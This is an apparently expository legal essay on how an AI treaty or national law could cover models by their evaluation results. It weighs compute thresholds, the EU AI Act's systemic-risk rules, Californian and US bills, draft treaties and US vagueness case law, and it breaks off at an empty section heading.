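# Legal certainty and domestic enforcement when an AI treaty covers models by their test results

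## How a treaty could cover AI models by their test results

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) needs a rule for deciding which AI models it covers. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model by running a vast number of calculations on text and other data. Drafters could select models by the amount or cost of that calculation, the number of users, or what the finished model can do. Under test-based coverage, a treaty or national law applies to a model because of its results in an agreed test.

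The legal difficulty arises largely because a developer may learn only after months of expensive training that the law applies to its model. A national court may then have to decide whether that law is clear enough to support an order, a fine or a prison sentence.

### What the test consists of

Specialists call the test an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common automated kind. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. Testers give the model a set of tasks, and software marks the answers. Some tasks are multiple-choice questions. Others call for free text, which a second language model often marks against a written scale. Testers measure practical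 skills in other ways. The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window, later with puzzles in which the model must break into a system, and more recently with multi-step attacks on simulated networks.

A test score depends on the procedure as well as the model. A test protocol is the written instructions for running and scoring the evaluation, including the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one, and different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. So a capability threshold,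 the level of test performance at which a legal duty begins, has no settled meaning until the protocol fixes these details. For example, "solves 60% of the tasks" could describe one attempt per task or the best of ten. NIST, the US standards body, was still collecting comments on draft practices in early 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

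### Why drafters look beyond computing power

Most existing rules instead count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure than test results. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its strictest class. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways of verifying them, and the four that set thresholds all set them in computing power.

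A major legal advantage of using compute is that developers can calculate it in advance. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that it will cross a compute threshold. A developer that wants to stay outside the law's scope can then shrink the run. Outside experts can also check the compute figure without seeing proprietary details.

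Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out. Definitions that rely on a proxy for a proxy tend to drift from their purpose, and compute thresholds do so quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligent AI, explains its own choice of limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, so a model with the same abilities would fall far below a threshold of 10²⁵.

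Developers also increasingly improve models after the initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They refine a model for particular tasks, or let it use more computing power while it works on an answer. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong. A compute threshold can also cover too many models. The EU figure dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Erben and colleagues had already advised raising it tenfold, because it would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

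A capability threshold addresses drafters' concerns more directly. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is an example. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by the model's developers, called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. A count of the operations used in training would have shown that the training run was big, but not that the model could hack. A hacking test would have identified the model by the ability that concerns drafters, but only once the model existed.

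That last point is why MIRI settled on compute. Its drafters write that they would ideally put thresholds on capabilities themselves, but nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. They add that people might cross a capability threshold by accident. The containment objection is very strong against a treaty meant to stop certain models from ever existing, but much weaker against one that governs their release, since a regulator can still test a finished model before the public gets it. The accident objection applies to both kinds of treaty.

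### How much a developer can know in advance

The risk of accident depends on how well developers can forecast test scores. They can use scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and compute to its error in predicting text, but attempts to extend these laws to performance on actual tasks have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as models grew, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small changes in set-up also affected the results. For example, one common-sense quiz gave an irregular curve in one group's experiments and a smooth one in another's.

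*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) follows predictably from the training budget. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same prediction error have the same capabilities, which is less helpful because those capabilities can still be hard to know beforehand. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute allows some prediction of performance across many tasks together but does not reliably predict performance on any one task, a distinction that makes the results easier to reconcile. If so, a treaty test built from a wide mix of tasks would give developers more warning than a test of one dangerous skill, though many drafters want to catch the dangerous skill.

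A developer can also test partly trained versions of a model. This gives some warning, but only after the developer has spent much of the money, and later refinement can still raise the score. If the developer can only forecast a score between 50% and 70%, it still does not know whether a rule with a 60% threshold will apply.

### Three jobs for a test

So far the test has had one job, to bring a model under the treaty. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out how this could run in practice. Their scheme, also written for the Commission's research centre, starts with a cheap general-knowledge exam, and a model that scores below 65% drops out. Two harder exams, in science and mathematics, have cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that clear these take the full set, and a formula then combines the scores.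 In the worked version, with each score written as a fraction:

Score = 2.60 × knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × coding − 5.25

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator picks. If the regulator picks OpenAI's GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99. A model that gets 65%, 40%, 60% and 90% on the four exams scores 0.91, so the treaty would not cover it. If its results in both science and mathematics were five percentage points higher, it would score 1.19 and be covered. The three researchers leave open whether their method is suitable as a legal tool.

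Test results can instead increase the duties of a developer whose model the treaty already covers. The treaty covers the model because of its training compute, and evaluations then determine what the developer must do. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper than the Commission study of the same name, recommends this order. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that in many treaty proposals the results determine whether a developer may continue developing a model or release it. Under this approach, a developer knows before training that the law will apply, but cannot know how heavy its obligations will be.

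A treaty could also use test results only to inform later changes to its limits. Under Article XIII of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency may test models that developers have lawfully trained, and the results help it judge whether the treaty's limits need revision. A developer doesn't break a rule if its model scores high. Any new limit applies to whoever trains the next model, so whether they have fair warning depends on when the agency publishes the limit and when it takes effect.

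An evaluation good enough for one of these purposes may be too weak for another. An agency can use a rough test to spot limits that look outdated, but supporting a conviction requires a much better test.

### From the treaty to a penalty

Suppose a treaty covers any model that solves at least 120 of a fixed set of 200 tasks, or 60%. A developer trains a model that solves 126 tasks in the evaluation, or 63%.

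The treaty by itself probably has no legal effect on this developer. Treaties mainly bind states, and a state's constitution determines how the obligation reaches a company. In a dualist state such as the United Kingdom, courts cannot enforce a treaty against anyone until Parliament passes implementing legislation, a national law that gives the treaty effect inside the country. In a monist state such as the Netherlands, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified and published it, and courts can apply the provisions that are precise enough to bind individuals. The United States is a mixed case. Its constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but courts directly enforce only self-executing treaties, which take effect without further legislation. A clause such as "each party shall ensure that covered models undergo a security review" places the duty on governments,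 and few courts would fine a company based on it alone, so in practice a state nearly always needs a statute to enforce the obligation against companies.

The legislature must decide how much of the test to write into that statute. *Legal Considerations* suggests that a general description of capability suits a statute, while exact criteria suit a regulation, which an agency can amend more easily. Making a regulation in the United States can still take from several months to several years. In the example, the statute might require a security review and set the penalty for skipping it, and the regulation might contain the 200 tasks, the 60% figure and the protocol.

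A national authority then runs the evaluation, or receives the developer's own results, and issues a coverage determination, which is an official decision that the model falls under the law. The authority may order the developer to hold back the model until the review is complete, and may fine the developer for releasing it anyway. The order and the fine are both administrative sanctions, which an official body imposes and a court can usually review. A criminal sanction requires a prosecutor, a trial and a conviction, and it may send an individual to prison, so courts generally demand a clearer rule and often proof of a guilty state of mind.

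Criminal cases also require stronger evidence. The party with the burden of proof must prove a disputed fact and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. An authority defending a fine may need to show only that its version is more likely than not, whereas a criminal court convicts on proof beyond reasonable doubt, or its local equivalent. Results from the same 126 tasks could therefore be enough to uphold the order but not to secure a conviction.

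### Four questions about the 126 tasks

If the authority published the tasks and the 60% threshold, the developer knew the rule before training but could not know how the model would score, whereas a driver can check the speedometer. Keeping the tasks secret gives the developer even less notice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that private questions reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data, while Hobbhahn and colleagues want every question public if developers are to test their own models. A treaty will struggle to keep the answers out of training data and also let developers test their own models.

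A national court can enforce the duty only if it has a basis in its own law and the rule is clear enough to apply. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising benchmarks and thresholds every six months. If a treaty did this, a court would have to know whether national law adopts each revision automatically or keeps the version the legislature saw.

The developer could appeal on the grounds that the testers allowed too many attempts, tested the wrong version of the model or marked answers wrongly. If it showed that seven of the 126 solutions did not count, the total would drop to 119, below the 60% threshold, and the duty would no longer apply. It could also argue that the threshold itself is arbitrary, but the same objection could be made to nearly any number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries.

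The law must also settle who has to prove what. The authority might have to prove that the model meets the threshold, or the law might presume so from a single result and leave the developer to disprove it. The EU already applies a similar presumption based on compute, which the provider has the burden of rebutting, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). What has to be proved also depends on whether the duty is tied to the test score or to danger. Scholefield and colleagues relay an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. The authority therefore has to establish only the score if the duty depends on it, but if the duty depends on danger, 126 solved tasks would not be enough to settle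 the matter.

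## What AI laws, bills and draft treaties say about test-based coverage

Among the laws in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to test-based coverage. It places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

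### The capability rule in the EU AI Act

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is that it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The second is that the European Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article specifies no benchmark, score or test protocol.

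Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects this level to change as capabilities increase. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

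A moving threshold makes the notice problem worse. Suppose the best models score 72% on some exam when a company starts training a model and 90% when it finishes. If the new model scores 75%, it would have been covered at the start but might not be at the end. To know in advance whether the rule applies, the company has to forecast its competitors' results as well as its own. With a fixed threshold of 60%, it would have to forecast only its own. The definition also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced" and which tests are used to decide.

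Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the same words for a different reason. They argue that a widely used model of middling ability can cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination, and they see no reason to call the harm systemic only when a frontier model causes it. This objection concerns the purpose of the class, but they also report earlier criticism that undefined capability benchmarks leave it unclear which models qualify and could lead to uneven, politically influenced designations.

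### Compute as the working test

Article 51(2) presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has these capabilities. The Commission can change this figure or add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, and could one day use them to add the exams and formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues designed. Until it adopts such an act, only compute figures trigger notification under the guidelines.

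In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission adds that it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations to notify it or take on the extra duties, unless it has designated their model. This does not quite match the statute. Under Article 51, a model belongs in the class if it has the capabilities, and under the guidelines the duties start when a model meets either condition. Read literally, these rules could cover a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, even though the Commission's answers indicate that its provider need do nothing. The Commission would find it hard to defend fining a provider that had relied on its advice, but a court deciding another dispute, such as a customer's claim, would not have to follow that advice.

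In practice, a provider can find its model in the class in three ways:

| Route | What triggers it | When the extra duties begin | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | When the model meets the condition, even if the provider disputes it | Arguments sent with the notification, then the EU courts |
| Designation on the criteria in Annex XIII | A Commission decision | When the Commission informs the provider | Reassessment after six months, or the EU courts |
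| Designation after a failure to notify | The Commission discovers the model | From the moment the model met the condition | The EU courts |

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the guidelines call for an estimate of the total before the run starts. A company planning a run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations would report that figure, to two significant digits, and explain how it made the estimate. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting operations while it develops the model.

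This timetable would work much less well with a capability trigger. The two weeks can run from the moment the model meets the requirement, whether or not anyone has tested it. A company that ran its evaluation a month after training could learn that its model was in the class only after the deadline had passed. If the Commission adds benchmarks to the triggers, it could avoid this by starting the two weeks when the company receives a valid result, but it would also need a rule on when the company must test.

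The rules on what counts as one model also suit compute better than tests. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model, for the sake of legal certainty. That works for compute because it is a running total of operations, which only goes up. Test scores differ between versions, so a test-based rule has to specify the version. If another company modifies the model, it becomes a provider in its own right only when the change is significant, which as a rough guide means using more than a third of the original training compute.

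### Test results as a defence

Test results currently enter the EU system mostly as evidence for excluding a model. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The guidelines ask for benchmark results to support this, and accept forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet.

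The provider must produce the evidence. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, so a provider whose results leave the matter in doubt will probably lose. Under Article 52, the provider presents its case with the notification, which can come before training begins, when the provider can only forecast the model's test scores. Such forecasts are often unreliable, but the Commission has said that it may consider new information that arrives later.

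A provider can also accept that its model has the relevant capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. It cannot base this argument on the model's safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that would be dangerous without its safety measures still presents a risk that someone must keep assessing, so the measures count towards compliance but do not affect classification. A similar rule in a treaty would require testers to examine the model with its safeguards off.

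If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends a draft decision, hears the provider, gives it access to the file and states its reasons. The extra duties continue throughout. If a model crosses the threshold on 1 April and the Commission decides on 1 September, the provider owes the duties for those five months whatever the outcome. They end only if the Commission accepts the arguments, from the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision or designate the model later on other grounds.

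### Designation by the Commission

A model could enter the class for its capabilities, with no compute figure involved, if the Commission designates it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Annex XIII*. These cover the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. They also cover benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. The Commission has said that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive.

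The annex attaches no weights or minimum scores to capability. Two models with the same test results could be treated differently because one has many more business customers, so a provider can hardly predict a designation. But the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, so nobody breaks the law by failing to foresee one. This arrangement is useful for a treaty because it allows a fairly loose standard for coverage without punishing providers for what they did before they knew they were covered. The drawback is that a dangerous model can be on sale while officials are still deciding.

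From six months after designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A company whose model has fallen well behind its rivals would have such a reason. If a company believes the testers examined the wrong version, it could not use this route, because the mistake did not arise after the decision. It would have to ask the EU courts to annul the designation, normally within two months, as companies have done after official classifications of their online platforms.

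### Testing powers and fines

The Act gives the Commission power to evaluate models itself or to appoint experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline. The testers may ask for the model's source code and weights (the parameters that make up the model), and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may submit reasoned objections.

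The regulation has no rules for scoring an evaluation, stating its margin of error or repeating a disputed test. To keep the evaluation confidential, one clause lets the Commission require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers did. This stops the provider from learning the questions and training its next model on them. It could also make a challenge harder, because a provider that wants to dispute seven of the 126 solutions in the earlier example may have no record of its own and have to depend on what the Commission discloses.

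Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the fuller file, and even they generally cannot see the Commission's internal documents. The regulation does not settle whether raw test transcripts count as internal documents, which could decide a case. These safeguards apply to fining proceedings. In a dispute about classification alone, the provider has the more general rights to be heard and to see its file.

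The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher under Article 101 of the Act. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This makes a vague rule somewhat less unfair, because a provider that could not reasonably have known its model's capabilities would have a decent argument that it did neither. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law.

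### Enforcement since August 2026

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Stan reported on the size of the evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and use formal powers where talks are not enough. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

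By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have designated any model on capability alone. The list of models in the class that Article 52 requires it to publish does not appear to be public yet either. The 10²⁵ figure is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The EU's experience so far therefore provides good evidence about running a compute rule with a right of rebuttal, but very little about running a capability rule.

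### A protein model outside the rules

ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a hard case for the capability rule. It predicts and designs proteins, which makes it useful for vaccines and possibly for biological weapons. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the stricter duties should apply to it. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge, from the model's documentation rather than an experiment, that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing and building the agent. Other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk.

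They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The compute threshold is one obstacle, but the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the kinds of input and output. The larger obstacle is that only a "general-purpose" model can have systemic risk under the Act, and such a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They give a model of weather or physical systems as an example that falls outside the definition.

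The paper overstates the training compute of the smallest ESM3, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that anyone can download. It gives a figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small units into which developers divide training data. With the 771 billion tokens the paper cites, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest version and about 4.5 × 10²³ for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters, so the published figure probably belongs to the largest. The smallest version therefore also falls short of the 10²³ mark for general-purpose models, and covering it is harder to justify than the paper suggests.

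Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that misses the indicative criteria can still, exceptionally, count as general-purpose if it really is general and capable across many tasks. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3, and then revise the guidelines to match. They also consider amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Treaty drafters should give that last option the most attention, because even a well-designed test for biological danger will not cover a specialised model that an earlier definition has already excluded.

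### How American drafters tried capability wording and dropped it

The United States had a capability definition before the EU did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied to a "dual-use foundation model", which *Legal Considerations* explains as a large model, trained on broad data, that performs at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Safeguards added by the developer did not exempt a model from the definition.

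This wording describes the danger well but would have been hard to enforce. It specified no test or score, and the phrase about easy modification meant that a developer could not determine whether a model was covered by testing only the unmodified version. For reporting duties, the order instead told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions and, until then, used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before a court had interpreted the definition.

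California's legislature came closer to a usable rule in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered a model trained with less compute if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained with that much in 2024. The reference year kept the standard fixed, unlike the one in the EU Act. Because the clause depended on reasonable expectation, an unexpectedly high test result would not by itself have brought a model under the law. This avoided some of the notice problem, but experts could still have argued at length about what a developer should have expected, and from which benchmarks.

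Companies and investors objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators amended it repeatedly. The final version replaced the capability clause, which could bring in models below the compute threshold, with a cost condition that could only narrow coverage. It would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. For example, the May version would have covered a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations that matched the 2024 reference on every benchmark, but the final version would not.

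Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The clause that the legislature had removed would have met part of that objection, since it covered models below the compute threshold. It would not have covered a narrow biological model that scored poorly on general benchmarks.

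### Current American law and proposals

California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, went back to a simple compute threshold. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used to refine the model later, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes the same approach. A company can tell from its own records whether either law applies.

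SB 53 does use capability thresholds, but in the framework that a large developer must publish. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer writes the threshold and chooses the test, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million if the developer doesn't follow its own framework. This leaves almost no problem of fair notice, because the developer wrote the rule itself. But two developers may set very different limits, and a vague framework leaves the state little to enforce. A treaty that needs the same rule in every country could not let each developer set its own threshold.

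Several members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would need an agreed measure of capability, so the SAFE AI Act would probably depend more on the quality of the tests than the other two proposals.

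A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to MONITOR. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence.

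The two approaches differ most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the threshold is 120 solved tasks, and a model solves 114 in one run and 126 in another under slightly different conditions. Under prior approval, the regulator can withhold consent until someone explains the difference, and the developer bears any losses from the delay. Under the leaked draft, the government would have to take those two results to court, where it would very likely lose, since even a clear pass on a hacking test falls short of proving imminent catastrophe. The developer could release the model in the meantime. Prior approval lets a regulator block a release because of a weak test, which is a reason to worry about arbitrary refusals. Requiring proof of imminent danger protects developers from this, but it also means that even a good test has little effect.

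### What the draft treaties use

The two most developed treaty proposals both start from compute. Article IV of MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, but allow somewhat smaller runs under supervision. Test results collected under Article XIII would only inform revisions of these limits.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in which test results matter much more. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A developer would know from its compute plan that it was subject to the audits, but not whether it could finish the model. "Unacceptable" would also need a detailed definition before a national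 court could uphold an order to stop.

Neither draft makes coverage depend on test results alone, nor do the other proposals with numerical thresholds that *How to Catch a GPU* compared. Drafters of a treaty that did so would have no working treaty text to copy. The closest examples are the EU's unused designation power and the abandoned clause in SB 1047.

The agreements governments have signed are much looser. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a legislature putting the Call into national law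 would have to write its own coverage rule.

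## What the constitutional rules on clear law require

Before a court enforces a coverage rule, it may have to decide whether the rule is clear enough to enforce. American courts apply the vagueness doctrine, under which a law is void if people cannot tell what it forbids or if it encourages arbitrary enforcement. European and Chinese criminal law start from *lex certa*, the principle that the law must define an offence clearly enough for people to foresee what is punishable. EU law also has a broader principle of legal certainty, which requires all rules to be clear and their application foreseeable.

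These principles protect people when they choose how to act, so whether a law satisfies them depends heavily on which act it punishes. If it is a crime to train a covered model, the developer has to decide whether to train before the model has a score. If the crime is to release a covered model without a security review, the developer can test the finished model first, and uncertainty during training costs it money but doesn't expose it to prosecution. The second kind of law, which includes the earlier example with its threshold of 120 tasks out of 200, is much easier to defend.

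### Fair notice and the "current rate of wages"

The US Supreme Court gave the classic American statement of the doctrine in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). An Oklahoma law required contractors working for the state to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Each day of violation was a separate offence, punishable by a fine of $50 to $500 or three to six months in prison. The General Construction Company, which was building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, paid six of its workers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner put the current rate at $3.60 and threatened to prosecute.

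Oklahoma defended its law much as a treaty drafter might defend a test score, arguing that the "current rate" was a fact anyone could discover by investigating and that the market set a single rate for each type of labour. But the commissioner's own survey had found daily rates from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court held that the phrase could mean the lowest rate, the highest or anything between, and that choosing one of them, or an average, was as likely to defeat the legislature's purpose as to serve it. The word "locality" added to the uncertainty, since two people walking away from the bridge would be unlikely to agree on where it ended. The Court held the law void because people of common intelligence had to guess at its meaning.

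Under the judgment, a law that uses technical terms is certain enough if the people it regulates know their special meaning well enough to apply them. A clause on AI could therefore use "pass@1", the engineers' name for success on a single attempt, even if no judge had heard of it. This reasoning does not cover "advanced capability", because that phrase has no such settled meaning.

### Looser rules for businesses

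The Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982) explains why some laws can be less precise than others. An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers along with records and jewellery, sued before the village tried to enforce the rule against it, and lost.

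According to the Court, economic regulation faces a less strict test, because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more imprecision when the penalties are civil. A requirement of intent or knowledge makes an unclear law less unfair, and regulations adopted later can narrow a loose statute. The test is stricter if the law threatens free speech. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* calls these distinctions "blunt categorizations", but drafters can still use them.

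Most of these factors favour a law on AI models. Large developers have lawyers and can write to the authority for guidance. Flipside's owner also asked for guidance but got a vague answer from the village attorney, who told him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". An AI authority could be more precise by giving binding answers about the test protocol, such as how many attempts the testers will allow.

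Three of the factors could instead count against the law. The village's penalties were nominally civil, but the Court accepted that they were "quasi-criminal" and that a relatively strict test might be appropriate. A court could treat a very large fine on an AI company the same way. Developers may also argue that releasing a model is a form of speech. Finally, a knowledge requirement helps only if there is a definite fact to know, and it gives developers a reason not to test their models, unless the law separately requires testing.

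### When both the measure and the limit are unclear

The Supreme Court case *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a man with a long criminal record who had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon. The maximum sentence was usually ten years in prison, but the minimum rose to 15 if the offender had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Violent felonies included any crime that "involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". When deciding whether a crime met this definition, earlier rulings required judges to ignore what the offender had actually done and imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime.

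The Court found that judges did not know how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime or how much risk was enough. It thought each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but the two together left too much to guesswork. The Court itself had tried to apply the clause in four earlier cases. Lower courts disagreed about individual crimes, which happens even under clear laws, but they also disagreed about what kind of inquiry to make, which the Court treated as stronger evidence of vagueness.

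In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in immigration law with the same two defects. Deportation is formally a civil matter, so the case shows that calling a sanction civil does not guarantee the looser test.

In *Johnson*, the majority did not question laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what someone really did, so a qualitative rule about an existing model might survive. A clause about hypothetical performance is more vulnerable. If a law covered any model that "could solve 60% of hacking tasks with reasonable elicitation", a judge would have to imagine a competent team of testers, guess its budget, and estimate how well the model would do in that team's tests. President Biden's revoked order had a similar weakness because it covered models that someone could easily modify to reach a dangerous level of performance.

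Such a clause may still be unconstitutionally vague even if some cases clearly fall under it. In *Johnson*, the Court recalled a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, which it had struck down in 1921 even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have broken it. This is hard to reconcile with *Hoffman Estates*, where the shop had to show that the ordinance was vague in all its applications. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also notes that people whose own conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others. A developer whose model solved 195 of 200 tasks on a single attempt would face that objection. It could cite *Johnson* in response, probably with more success against a prison sentence than against a fine.

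### A fact that is hard to prove and a fact that does not exist

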